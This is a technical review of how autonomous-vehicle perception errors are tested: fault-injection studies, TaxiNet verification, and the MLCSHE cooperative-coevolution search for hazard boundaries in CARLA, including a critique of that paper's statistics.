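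The injection program changed the list of vehicle positions before the list reached the controller. Of the study's 18,356 drives, 8,695 had no injected errors. These baseline drives still included ordinary sensor noise, and about one in a hundred ended in a collision. With injected errors, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high.

| Injected error | What the program did | Collision odds compared with baseline (95% interval) | Fall in average minimum distance |
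|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Hid one of the first three crossing vehicles | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | Hid all vehicles in a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Rotated all positions by 5° to 25° | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) | 1.72 m |
| Phantom | Added a vehicle that did not exist | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) | 1.60 m |
| Latency | Delayed all positions by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) | 1.11 m |
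| Linear drift | Changed all distances to the intersection by the same proportion, up to 100% | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) | 1.52 m |

The size and direction of an error often mattered more than its type. Rotating the positions by 5° to the right had no significant effect, but 10° multiplied the odds of a collision by 4.1 and 25° by 7.2. Rotating them to the left had no significant effect at any angle, probably because of the direction the traffic came from. A delay of 0.29 seconds also had no significant effect, but 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. The hazard boundary for this intersection therefore lies roughly between 5° and 10° of rotation to the right and between 0.29 and 0.58 seconds of delay.

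Some errors made the drives safer, which suggests that more error does not always mean more danger. When the program hid or invented the third crossing vehicle, the odds of a collision fell to 0.24 times the baseline. The same errors with the first and second vehicles raised the odds to 6.1 and 5.0 times the baseline.

Linear drift was the only error type without a significant effect on collisions, although it reduced the average minimum distance by 1.52 metres. Nascimento and colleagues interpret the smaller distance as a hidden risk that could lead to collisions in other conditions. The lack of a significant effect on collisions does not show that linear drift is harmless. They ran about 500 drives with it, and at the estimated odds fewer than ten would end in a collision, so the interval for the odds of a collision runs from modestly below the baseline to 2.7 times the baseline.

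The distance result has a more serious problem. In half of the test conditions, the program decided once per drive whether to inject the error, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. On average, 18.2% of these drives contained an injected error. Yet the average minimum distance across all these drives was 1.73 metres below the baseline of 8.62 metres. If the drives without an error matched the baseline, the average could have fallen by at most 1.57 metres (18.2% of 8.62), even if every drive with an error had a minimum distance of zero.

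So the drives with the injection program switched on must have differed from the baseline in some other way, perhaps because the extra program changed the timing of the simulation. The reduction was also almost the same at an injection probability of 1% (1.62 metres) as at 50% (1.77 metres). The 1.52-metre reduction for linear drift is therefore weak evidence of a hidden risk.

The collision results are more credible because they depend on how often errors occurred. The odds of a collision were 0.64 times the baseline at an error probability of 1%, not a significant difference, and 8.53 times the baseline at 50%. These ratios probably understate the danger of an error that is present, since many drives in the comparison contained none. The study covers one intersection and one simple controller, so the order of the six error types may well be different elsewhere.

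### Grading errors on recorded drives

Each attempt at injecting errors requires a simulation. The effort-based metrics of Kaul and colleagues require only a recording with the correct positions marked, so they can help a tester choose which errors to try first.

For an object that moves at constant speed, the required braking is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv × t))

where R is the distance to the object, Δv the speed at which the car is closing in on it, and t the car's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. If a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s and first detects it at 30 metres, it has to brake at 4.4 m/s². At 20 metres, it has to brake at 7.3 m/s², which is above their limit of 6 m/s² for the most severe class.

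They score a missed object by the highest braking rate required while the system misses it, taking the object's acceleration into account. For a phantom, they multiply the average braking rate by the time the phantom lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose. In one recording, a phantom that required gentle braking at 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s. Another required harder braking, at 6.4 m/s², but lasted 1.5 seconds and scored 9.5 m/s.

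A separate score gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object. In one case, the detector missed a car straight ahead, and the braking score reached its upper limit of 10 m/s². But the autonomous vehicle could have steered around the car with a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s², as in a gentle lane change.

The scores can become unrealistically high because the car in a recording never reacts to a phantom. The highest phantom score on nuScenes was a speed loss of 200 m/s, which is far more than the top speed of any road car.

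The number of missed objects the method keeps also depends heavily on how it selects them. Its standard check keeps 98% because it counts any collision that is physically possible if both vehicles change speed or direction. A stricter check, which predicts a single path for each vehicle, keeps only 2%.

### Computing every safe sequence of outputs

All these methods test a selection of errors. If the vehicle is simple enough, researchers can compute every sequence of perception outputs that keeps it safe. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing.

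The result, called the weakest assumption, is the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that still guarantees the aircraft's safety. Any network that violates it could lead to a failure. The computation does not involve TaxiNet or the camera.

In their smallest model, the taxiway is 16 metres wide and divided lengthwise into three strips. The aircraft can point left, straight ahead or right, which gives nine possible estimates. At each step, the controller receives an estimate and steers left, goes straight or steers right. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees. It starts in the centre strip, pointing straight ahead. The model's rules give the following results:

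| True state | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | Left strip, pointing left | No change | Right strip, pointing right |
| Left strip, pointing left | Failure | Failure | Left strip, pointing straight |
| Left strip, pointing straight | Failure | No change | Centre, pointing right |
| Centre, pointing right | Centre, pointing straight | Right strip, pointing right | Failure |
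| Right strip, pointing right | Right strip, pointing straight | Failure | Failure |
| Right strip, pointing straight | Centre, pointing left | No change | Failure |
| Centre, pointing left | Failure | Left strip, pointing left | Centre, pointing straight |

The algorithm first combines the controller, the aircraft's movements and the safety rule into one network of states, and hides everything except the signals from the perception network (and, in one version, the aircraft's true position).

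The algorithm then works backwards from failure, marking a state as a failure too if every possible network output there leads to the aircraft failing. In the example, every state has at least one safe command, so the algorithm marks no further states.

Next, the algorithm merges the states that the same sequence of outputs could lead to. If any of these states is a failure, it excludes the sequence, because those outputs don't guarantee safety. It places no restriction on outputs that can never occur. Finally, it removes all failures, and the remaining paths are exactly the safe sequences.

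Three of the nine possible estimates lead to each command. All nine are safe as the first output, because no single command from the starting state causes a failure. Of the 81 possible pairs of estimates, 45 are safe, and of the 729 possible sequences of three, 243 are safe. For this small model, the border between safe and excluded sequences is the complete hazard boundary, with no statistical uncertainty.

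The example also shows that a network can always be wrong without causing harm. If the aircraft is centred and pointing straight but the network keeps estimating "left strip, pointing right", both parts of the estimate are wrong, but the controller goes straight and the aircraft stays on the centre line indefinitely. If the network instead first estimates "left strip, pointing straight", only the position is wrong, but the controller steers right and the aircraft is soon in the right strip and pointing right. If the next estimate is then "centre, pointing straight", the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

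Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive simpler rules that apply to one image at a time. For example, when the aircraft is in the right strip and pointing right, the network is allowed certain errors in either position or heading, as long as the controller still steers left. Their industrial partner uses these rules to help write requirements for the network. Developers could also train a network to satisfy the rules, which is less demanding than training it to be right every time, but the paper leaves this for later work.

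The guarantee holds only while the network satisfies the assumption. Based on TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images, the calculated probability of a violation approaches 100% as the aircraft keeps taxiing. It rises much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. A system that checks the outputs as they arrive would therefore have to intervene eventually.

### Adding lighting conditions

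The weakest assumption separates safe from unsafe outputs but gives no probabilities. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) added probabilities by replacing the camera and TaxiNet with a table of how often the network gives each estimate in each true state. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 4,748 of 7,035 images (67.5%). The table works like a perception error model, but the rest of the model is small enough for a program to calculate the probability of failure without random simulations.

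A single table hides large differences between conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They therefore made a separate table for each lighting condition and calculated the risk over two periods of 20 steps. They assumed at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts centred and pointing straight.

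| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Both lightings pooled | Both lightings pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled table gives a risk ten times too high for an aircraft that stays in bright light and too low for one that stays in the dark.

Watson and colleagues also derive a limit for lighting that changes in an unknown order. Suppose that, from a given set of starting conditions, the risk in one period is at most ε in either lighting, and that an aircraft that survives the period still meets those conditions. Then the risk over k periods is at most

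1 − (1 − ε)^k

For TaxiNet they proved this with ε = 0.306. The limit is valid but not very useful, because it rises from 30.6% for one period to 51.8% for two and 83.9% for five. They warn that the probabilities come from a highly simplified model. Like Innes and Ramamoorthy's method, the calculation treats errors at successive steps as independent once the state and the lighting are known.

### The cost of a guarantee

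A formal analysis covers every case in its model, including rare sequences that a search would probably miss. But the guarantee applies to the model, and in the small taxiing example the aircraft moves sideways by a third of the taxiway in one step. A finer model is more realistic but takes longer to analyse. Păsăreanu and colleagues increased the number of strips from 3 to 101:

| Possible estimates | States in the model of controller and aircraft | States in the weakest assumption | Computing time |
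|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The assumption stays small, but increasing the number of estimates from 153 to 303 made the computation 28 times slower. An object detector has far more possible outputs. If each of the four coordinates of a box had only ten possible values, a single object would allow 10,000 outputs per frame. Grouping outputs that lead to the same command would help, as it does in the taxiing example, but it requires knowing in advance how the controller responds to each output.

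A full driving system also has a tracker, a prediction module and a planner that store information from earlier frames, and nobody has a small, exact model of how they work together in traffic. A tester therefore has to give up the guarantee, run the actual software in a simulator, and search for the scenario and the sequence of errors together.

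## Searching scenarios and detector behaviour together

MLCSHE uses cooperative coevolution to search for the hazard boundary. It evolves scenarios and detector behaviours in two separate populations and combines them only to run a simulation. An ordinary genetic algorithm could instead treat each case as a single list of settings covering both the scenario and the detector behaviour. Cooperative coevolution goes back to *A Cooperative Coevolutionary Approach to Function Optimization* (Potter and De Jong, 1994), which compared it with a traditional genetic algorithm and reported encouraging results.

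### Scoring half a case

Whether a scenario such as a rainy night is safe depends on how the detector behaves, so a scenario can't be given a boundary score by itself. The algorithm therefore pairs each scenario with several behaviours, simulates the pairs, and calculates the scenario's score from the results. It scores each behaviour in the same way. It then breeds each population separately, so scenarios exchange settings only with other scenarios.

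Luke, Sullivan and Abidi (2011), in *Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution*, use a football team as an example. A programmer can improve the goalkeeper's behaviour to some extent without changing the other players, but how good that behaviour is still depends on the defenders.

The split lets the search reuse a promising half of a case. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, a dangerous detector error exists only as part of a complete case, and a child may inherit it together with a scenario in which it does no harm. Cooperative coevolution keeps the error in its own population and tries it in several scenarios.

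Pairing every member of one population with every member of the other gives the most information but takes the most simulations. The rule that needs the fewest simulations pairs each member only with the best member of the other population. According to *A Survey on Distributed Evolutionary Computation* (2023), this suits problems whose parts don't interact, but otherwise the search easily gets stuck on a mediocre solution. Many algorithms therefore keep a small archive of members from each population and pair every member of the other population with them.

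The algorithm also has to combine several results into one score. Suppose scenario A has a boundary score of 0.30 with each of three behaviours, while scenario B scores 0.05 with one and 0.60 with the other two. Lower is better, so averaging would rank A ahead of B (0.30 against 0.42), although only B is part of a case close to the boundary. MLCSHE uses each scenario's best result, which ranks B first. Luke and colleagues cite earlier work that also found that using the best result was most effective.

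### Why splitting can help when the parts interact

Whether a detection error is dangerous depends on the scenario, so a search that changes only the scenario or only the detector behaviour at each step can get stuck. Suppose lower scores are better, and a night scenario with a late detection scores 0.15, a rain scenario with a misplaced bounding box scores 0.05, and the other two combinations each score 0.60. If the search has only the first pair, changing either the scenario or the detection error alone makes the score worse, so it never reaches the better pair.

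Duan, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Coevolution for Non-Separable Large-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, describe such a trap as a Nash equilibrium, which in game theory is a situation where no player can do better by acting alone. They argue that any way of splitting a problem carries this risk. A varied partner archive reduces the risk because it may pair the rain scenario with the misplaced box by chance.

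Duan and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Jansen and Wiegand, who found that splitting a problem does not always hurt when its parts interact, and does not always help when they are independent. Weak interaction often allows fast progress, while strong interaction can make it very slow.

Luke and colleagues tested the split on eight mathematical functions of 100 variables, with a million evaluations per run. They expected many small populations to do badly on functions whose variables interacted strongly. But with the best way of choosing partners, results generally improved as they increased the number of populations, at least up to 50, which they could not explain.

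MLCSHE has only two populations, one of scenarios with seven settings each and one of behaviours with 22. The search over behaviours therefore still covers about three quarters of the original 29 dimensions. A separate population for each detected object would be a natural next step, but Sharifi and colleagues did not test this.

It may also be best to split the problem only for part of the search. In *WCC*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to switch between split and undivided search on problems with around 1,000 variables. The program used undivided search more when the variables interacted more. On problems with strong interaction, it typically started with split search and then switched to undivided search to finish.

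That order also makes sense for the hazard boundary. Splitting the search could help find new stretches of the boundary, and an undivided search could then refine cases in which scenario and behaviour already fit together. This would also fit a result from the driving experiment, where the ordinary genetic algorithm found a few cases with lower scores than any MLCSHE found. However, Qiu and colleagues allowed over a million evaluations, about a thousand times as many as MLCSHE had, so their schedule may not transfer to a search with so few.

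### Describing a drive with 29 settings

The seven scenario settings are the curve and length of the road, the start and end points, the density of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. CARLA has ten weather parameters, but Sharifi and colleagues replaced them with a single choice among seven presets, from clear to hard rain, to keep the search small. The time of day can be noon, sunset or night. The settings do not include other vehicles, although the safety requirement concerns the distance to the vehicle in front.

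A detector behaviour consists of up to two object tracks, each with 11 settings:

- a label, which is either pedestrian or vehicle
- the times at which detection starts and ends
- four coordinates for the first box
- four coordinates for the last box

The program fills in the boxes between the first and the last along a straight line. If x₁ is a coordinate at the start time t₁ and x₂ the same coordinate at the end time t₂, its value at time t is

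x(t) = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) × (t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁)

For example, if a box is 60 pixels wide at step 40 and 240 pixels wide at step 100, it is 150 pixels wide at step 70.

This stops objects from wandering around the image and makes the search much smaller. A track needs only eight coordinates, whereas an object whose box can vary freely in every frame needs 2,400 for 30 seconds.

The camera images are not among the 29 settings. MLCSHE records them with each case, but breeding never changes them.

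### One generation of the search

MLCSHE starts with random scenarios and random behaviours. At first, each partner archive contains its whole population, so the first generation simulates every possible pair. Each generation then follows the same steps:

1. Pair every scenario with every behaviour in the behaviour archive, and every behaviour with every scenario in the scenario archive. If this gives a member fewer partners than a set minimum, add random ones.
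2. Simulate the pairs that have not come up before, and label each one safe or unsafe.
3. Add them to a case archive, which contains every case simulated so far, and recompute the boundary score of every case in it.
4. Give each scenario and each behaviour the lowest score of any case that contains it.
5. Rebuild each partner archive from the member with the best score and a few random members, leaving out any that are too similar to one already chosen.
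6. Select parents by drawing a few members at random and taking the best of them. Each child receives every setting from one parent or the other at random, and mutation then changes some settings.
7. Repair invalid children, such as those with a box outside the 800-pixel-wide image, and combine the children with the partner archive to form the next population.

The partner archives reduce the number of simulations. With ten members in each population and three in each archive, a generation needs at most 51 simulations (30 + 30, minus nine pairs counted twice), whereas testing every pair would need 100.

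There are more elaborate ways to choose an archive. The iCCEA algorithm, for example, keeps only partners that change how the members of the other population rank. Sharifi and colleagues rejected such methods because they require additional evaluations, and each would be a five-minute simulation here. In their tests on a simple mathematical problem, an archive of only the best members worked about as well as one that also included random members. They chose the second for its diversity.

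The simpler choice seems reasonable, because Luke and colleagues found that testing each member with a second set of partners brought only small improvements. They took this as a reason to doubt that complex archives are necessary.

### Three speeds and three detection distances

As a small example, suppose the braking car's scenarios are speeds of 10, 15 and 20 m/s, and the behaviours are first detections at 20, 35 and 50 metres. The threshold p is 0.1, and each partner archive holds at most two members.

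The distance between two cases is the average of their speed difference, as a share of the 10 m/s range, and their detection difference, as a share of the 30-metre range. Cases no more than 0.25 apart are neighbours, so each case's neighbours are the ones directly above, below and beside it in the table. The first generation simulates all nine cases:

| Speed | Detection at 20 m | Detection at 35 m | Detection at 50 m |
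|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | safe, 0.77 | safe, 0.43 | safe, 0.51 |
| 15 m/s | unsafe, 0.83 | safe, 0.74 | safe, 0.43 |
| 20 m/s | unsafe, 1.00 | unsafe, 0.83 | safe, 0.77 |

Speeds of 10 and 15 m/s both score 0.43, and 20 m/s scores 0.77. Detection at 35 and 50 metres also scores 0.43, and detection at 20 metres scores 0.77.

Suppose the ties are broken in favour of 15 m/s and 35 metres, and the random places in the archives go to 20 m/s and 20 metres. Breeding then adds a new speed of 17 m/s and a new detection distance of 28 metres. The second generation has eight pairs, four of which the search has already simulated. The other four are:

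| New case | First detection needed at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 m/s, detection at 20 m | 34.1 m | unsafe |
| 17 m/s, detection at 35 m | 34.1 m | safe |
| 15 m/s, detection at 28 m | 27.75 m | safe |
| 20 m/s, detection at 28 m | 44.8 m | unsafe |

The search does not pair 17 m/s with 28 metres, because neither newcomer is in a partner archive yet.

Both new safe cases are within a metre of the true border, so they are the kind of case the search is meant to find. But they score 0.74 and 0.79, worse than the case with 15 m/s and detection at 50 metres, which still scores 0.43 although it is more than 22 metres from the border. With so few neighbours, even one unsafe drive moves the upper end of the confidence interval far above the threshold.

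The problem also affects larger examples. At a threshold of 0.1, if two cases have the same number of simulated neighbours and that number is below 25, a case with only safe neighbours always scores better than one with any unsafe neighbours. Early in a run, selection therefore favours scenarios and behaviours from the safest areas.

The random archive members and strong mutation work against this. MLCSHE did eventually find cases with scores below 0.05, which no entirely safe neighbourhood can reach at this threshold. But it may have run many simulations far from the boundary first. Sharifi and colleagues do not discuss this effect. A score that ignored entirely safe neighbourhoods might avoid some of those simulations.

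### Scores that change during the search

In the example, the case with 15 m/s and detection at 35 metres is not simulated again in the second generation, but its score improves from 0.74 to 0.60 because it has gained two safe neighbours.

Scores can also get worse. A case with 4 unsafe neighbours out of 40 scores 0.145. The score improves to 0.10 if the next ten neighbours are all safe, but worsens to 0.35 if they are all unsafe. By then, the search may have bred several generations from that case.

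In MLCSHE, the value of a combination depends on which other drives the search has run. Most theory about cooperative coevolution doesn't cover this case. The analysis by Duan and colleagues, for example, assumes that a given combination always has the same value. Results about when a coevolutionary search settles on a good solution therefore don't apply directly to MLCSHE.

Recomputing the scores is still better than keeping the old ones, because the final scores then use all the available evidence. It also takes little computation, since even 1,300 cases have only about 845,000 pairs and the program can reuse the distances it has already calculated.

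### Choosing the final cases

When MLCSHE has used all its allotted simulations, it filters the case archive twice. It first keeps only the cases whose boundary score is below a chosen cut-off, which selects for closeness to the boundary. For variety, it then requires any two of the remaining cases to be more than a set distance apart.

The number of cases kept can depend on the order in which the program processes them. Suppose three cases pass the first filter and lie in a row, each 0.15 from the next, and kept cases must be at least 0.2 apart. The program keeps only one case if it starts with the middle one, but two if it starts at either end.

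The filter works on every case simulated during the run, so a good case counts even if its scenario and behaviour were dropped from the populations generations earlier. A typical evolutionary search looks for a single best solution, and the members of each population may end up very similar. MLCSHE needs many different cases, so it preserves them in the case archive.

### What two straight tracks leave out

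The search cannot represent detection that flickers on and off repeatedly, but it can imitate a single gap by using one track before the gap and another after it. This takes up both tracks, so the detector reports nothing else for the whole drive.

More seriously, the detector's output is replaced by at most two tracks, so in a street with a dozen visible cars and pedestrians, the simulated detector misses at least ten of them. The search space therefore contains no correct detector behaviour for a busy street and hardly any that resembles a good detector's, even though a deployed car would show such behaviour most often.

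Straight-line tracks also fit an approaching object poorly. Suppose a car drives at constant speed towards a stopped vehicle, from 40 metres away to 10, and the width of the vehicle's box grows from 60 to 240 pixels. Halfway through, the car is 25 metres away and the correct width is 96 pixels. The straight-line track gives 150 pixels, which would be correct at 16 metres. If the driving software estimates distance from the size of the box, it will brake too early. Interpolating distance instead of pixels would fix this, but adding more tracks would not.

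The search also fixes all the boxes before the drive begins, so they do not change when the car responds to them. Suppose a track shows a vehicle getting steadily larger, and the car brakes to a stop. The box continues to grow, as if the vehicle were reversing towards the car. A real detector's boxes would depend on the new camera images.

One alternative would be to evolve errors instead of boxes. A behaviour could then be "miss the nearest vehicle from second 4 to second 6" or "place every box 10% too far to the left". The simulator has the position of every object, so it could compute the correct boxes at each step and apply the error to them. The boxes would then follow the car's movements, and a behaviour with no errors would be a perfect detector.

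Defining detector errors relative to the objects in a scenario would probably also suit cooperative coevolution better than using fixed tracks. A fixed track may cover a van in one scenario and empty pavement in another, so its score in one scenario is a poor guide to its score in the next, whereas missing the nearest vehicle for two seconds means much the same in every scenario. However, someone has to decide which kinds of error to include, and the search would miss any kind they left out.

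### CoCoMEGA: the same search with a different goal

Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, adapted this kind of search to look for suspicious driving instead of a boundary. Their program, CoCoMEGA, also has one population of scenarios, but its other population contains changes to a scenario, such as adding a pedestrian or turning sunshine into rain.

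Each test simulates the original scenario and the changed one, and compares the two drives. For example, if the change puts a pedestrian in front of the car, the car should drive at least 20% slower than in the original. If the fog gets denser, the steering angle should stay within one degree of the original. Testers call such rules metamorphic relations. They are useful when nobody can say exactly how a car should drive in a scenario, but it is clear how changing the scenario should affect the driving.

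CoCoMEGA looks for the largest violations of these rules, so a test's score depends only on its own two drives and does not change later. CoCoMEGA does not control the detector's output. The tests ran Interfuser, a driving system that combines camera and lidar data, in the CARLA simulator, with 200 simulations per search.

CoCoMEGA found more severe and more varied violations than random search and a standard genetic algorithm. Experts who reviewed the violations judged most of them to be real safety risks. This is further evidence that splitting helps in driving tests, but it isn't from an independent group, because Lionel Briand co-authored both studies. CoCoMEGA also has mechanisms for keeping its populations diverse, which may account for part of its lead over the genetic algorithm.

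One of these mechanisms, called fitness clearing, removes the score of any member that is too similar to a better one, so near-copies rarely breed. Clearing would be harder to use in MLCSHE, because MLCSHE needs many similar drives to estimate what share of a case's neighbours are unsafe.

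## What the CARLA experiment found

Sharifi and colleagues compared MLCSHE with a standard genetic algorithm and with random search, using a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. In most comparisons, MLCSHE found two to three times as many different cases near the estimated boundary as the genetic algorithm. But the genetic algorithm found the cases with the best boundary scores. Also, one of the differences the researchers call significant does not meet their own standard for significance.

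### The car and the three searches

The simulated car ran Pylot, which was then one of the highest-ranked modular driving systems on CARLA's public leaderboard. The leaderboard scores driving on 11 measures, including collisions, red-light violations and completed routes. Pylot has also driven a real vehicle.

The cases had the 29 settings already described, the safety requirement was the 1.5-metre gap to the vehicle in front, and the threshold p was 0.1.

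The researchers ran each search ten times, with a budget of 1,300 simulations per run. The total was 39,000 simulations of about five minutes each, which took 75 days with two running in parallel.

Random search chose every case at random. The genetic algorithm and MLCSHE used the same boundary score, but they differed in more than whether they split each case into scenario and behaviour:

| | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
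|---|---|---|
| Population | 60 cases | 10 scenarios and 10 behaviours |
| Crossover rate | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Mutation rate | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Partner archives | None | Up to 3 members each, at least 0.4 apart |
| Origin of these values | Published recommendations | Tuning on two mathematical test problems |

### Counting distinct boundary solutions

The researchers measured success by counting distinct boundary solutions, the cases that pass both the final filter for boundary score and the final filter for distance from other cases. At a cut-off of 0.10, for example, the whole 95% interval for the unsafe share around a case must lie between 1% and 19%.

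The distance between two cases gives equal weight to the categorical settings and the numerical ones. If all seven scenario settings and both object labels are categorical, two cases with identical boxes and detection times must differ in at least four of these nine settings to be more than 0.2 apart. Two cases with the same nine settings must differ in the numerical ones by more than 40% of their range on average to be that far apart.

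Sharifi and colleagues used minimum distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Beyond 0.3, they say, even MLCSHE found too few cases for a safety monitor. These are the average counts per run at a minimum distance of 0.2, with 95% intervals:

| Boundary score below | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 19.4 ± 6.8 | 9.2 ± 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 57.5 ± 6.7 | 18.8 ± 3.3 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
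| 0.20 | 101.6 ± 6.5 | 29.8 ± 2.8 | 17.0 ± 7.3 |

The 0.10 row is probably the most informative, because at that cut-off both evolutionary searches still find a fair number of cases and neighbourhoods in which every drive was safe are excluded. The 0.20 cut-off allows such neighbourhoods, which may explain much of random search's jump from 0.5 to 17.0 and could also inflate the other two counts.

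The counts also depend heavily on the minimum distance between cases. At a cut-off of 0.10, MLCSHE found 166.8 cases more than 0.1 apart, but only 17.9 more than 0.3 apart. The genetic algorithm found 66.7 and 8.0 at the same two distances.

### Why the genetic algorithm wins at 0.03

No search found a case with a score below 0.01, because 1,300 simulations are too few for a confidence interval that narrow. A score below 0.03 requires about 460 neighbours, so a search can reach it only by running over a third of its simulations in one neighbourhood.

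The genetic algorithm is more likely to do that. With a mutation rate of 0.01, at most about one child in four receives any new value, and the others only recombine settings already in the population. Its simulations therefore tend to accumulate in a few areas. Its 3.8 cases must also share many of their neighbours, since separate neighbourhoods would have taken about 1,750 simulations. MLCSHE mutates every child and keeps different partners in its archives, so it spreads the same budget more widely.

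Sharifi and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that the genetic algorithm's cases at 0.03 are probably of little use for a safety monitor, because they cover a very limited part of the boundary. This is plausible, but the researchers do not say how many cases a monitor needs, so it is hard to judge why 3.8 would be too few and 19.4 enough. The genetic algorithm would have been the better choice for learning a short stretch of the boundary precisely.

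### How the counts grew with the budget

The researchers also recorded the counts after every 130 simulations. MLCSHE starts slowly because its first generation pairs all ten scenarios with all ten behaviours, which takes 100 simulations. In the first 130 simulations, it completes only one generation, while the genetic algorithm completes two.

After about 260 simulations, MLCSHE was ahead at cut-offs of 0.05 and above, except at 0.05 with the smallest minimum distance. At these cut-offs, the genetic algorithm soon levelled off, while MLCSHE kept finding new cases until the budget ran out. At a cut-off of 0.03 and minimum distances of 0.1 and 0.2, the genetic algorithm rather than MLCSHE was still improving at the end.

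Sharifi and colleagues say they chose 1,300 simulations because this was enough for the counts to converge in preliminary runs, but in the main experiment MLCSHE's counts were still rising. MLCSHE found 57.5 cases in two and a half days. With a longer run, it would probably have found more, and it might have found its first cases below 0.03.

### Where the text and the statistics disagree

The researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test at a significance level of 0.01. The test ranks the runs of two searches by their counts and checks whether one search's runs tend to rank higher. They also report an effect size, the probability that a randomly chosen MLCSHE run finds more cases than a randomly chosen run of the other search, with ties counting half. An effect size of 0.5 means no difference, and they treat anything above 0.71 as large.

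The tests against the genetic algorithm at a cut-off of 0.05 gave these results:

| Minimum distance | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 19.4 | 9.2 | 0.0488 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 0.0034 | 0.89 |

According to the text, MLCSHE's lead is significant at every cut-off from 0.05 up, except in the comparison at a minimum distance of 0.1. But another comparison has a p-value of 0.0488, which is also above the 0.01 threshold, so there are two exceptions. The text also states that MLCSHE's effect size is above 0.71 in every comparison, but the table gives 0.51 for one of them. Sharifi repeats both statements in his thesis a year later.

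The lead at a minimum distance of 0.2 may well be real, since the two 95% intervals do not overlap, but it isn't established at the significance level the researchers chose. The errors matter mainly because 0.05 is the strictest cut-off at which MLCSHE found anything, and only one of the three comparisons at that cut-off supports the claim.

The results at cut-offs of 0.10 and above are much stronger. All nine p-values against the genetic algorithm are below 0.0005, and in eight of the nine comparisons every MLCSHE run found more cases than every run of the genetic algorithm. The experiment included 12 tests between these two searches. If the significance level were divided by 12 to allow for chance findings, these nine results would still be significant, but the one at a cut-off of 0.05 and a distance of 0.3 would not.

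Sharifi and colleagues did not test the genetic algorithm's lead at 0.03, marking the comparison as not applicable because MLCSHE had found no cases. But the test can still rank ten runs that each found zero cases. The genetic algorithm's average of 3.8 has an interval from 2.2 to 5.4, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

### A count without a total

Sharifi and colleagues argue that the number of distinct boundary solutions measures both how close the search gets to the boundary and how much of the boundary it covers. The number is a reasonable measure of closeness, as far as the boundary score can be trusted, but it is doubtful as a measure of coverage because nobody knows how many distinct cases the whole boundary would contain.

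The braking car's boundary runs from a first detection at 14.8 metres at 10 m/s to one at 44.8 metres at 20 m/s. When speed and first-detection distance are scaled to these ranges, the two ends are a distance of 1 apart, and at most five points on the curve can be more than 0.2 from one another. A search that found four such points would have covered most of the boundary.

The full extent of Pylot's hazard boundary is unknown, so MLCSHE's 57.5 cases could be most of it or a tiny part. The count supports the claim that MLCSHE found more variety than the genetic algorithm, but it doesn't show how many dangerous combinations remain undiscovered, which is what a safety engineer would most like to know.

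The cases may also not be near a boundary at all. If one drive in ten ended in a violation by chance, whatever the scenario or the detector's output, every case with enough neighbours would score well at p = 0.1, even though there would be no boundary to find. This example is extreme, and the boxes probably do affect the driving. But the paper does not report what share of the drives was unsafe or how much that share varied between regions. Both figures would be easy to calculate from the simulation records.

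### Why random search did so badly

The researchers take random search's very low counts as a sign that the problem is hard. The counts may be low partly because a search can improve the boundary score only by simulating many similar cases.

Random search rarely does this. If it draws each setting evenly from its range, two of its cases are typically more than 0.4 apart. MLCSHE pairs each scenario with several behaviours, and two cases with the same scenario but unrelated behaviours are typically only about 0.2 apart. MLCSHE's cases therefore have more neighbours even before selection has any effect.

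So random search may have simulated cases close to the boundary that its scores don't reflect. A fairer comparison would rescore a few cases from each search, using the same number of new random neighbours for each case. This would also make the comparison with the genetic algorithm fairer, because each search is currently scored using the cases it simulated itself.

### Was the split responsible?

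MLCSHE as a whole did better than one version of a genetic algorithm in the experiment. We can't tell how much of that advantage comes from evolving scenarios and behaviours separately, because the mutation rates also differ by a factor of 100 and only MLCSHE has archives that enforce variety. Either difference could increase the number of distinct cases.

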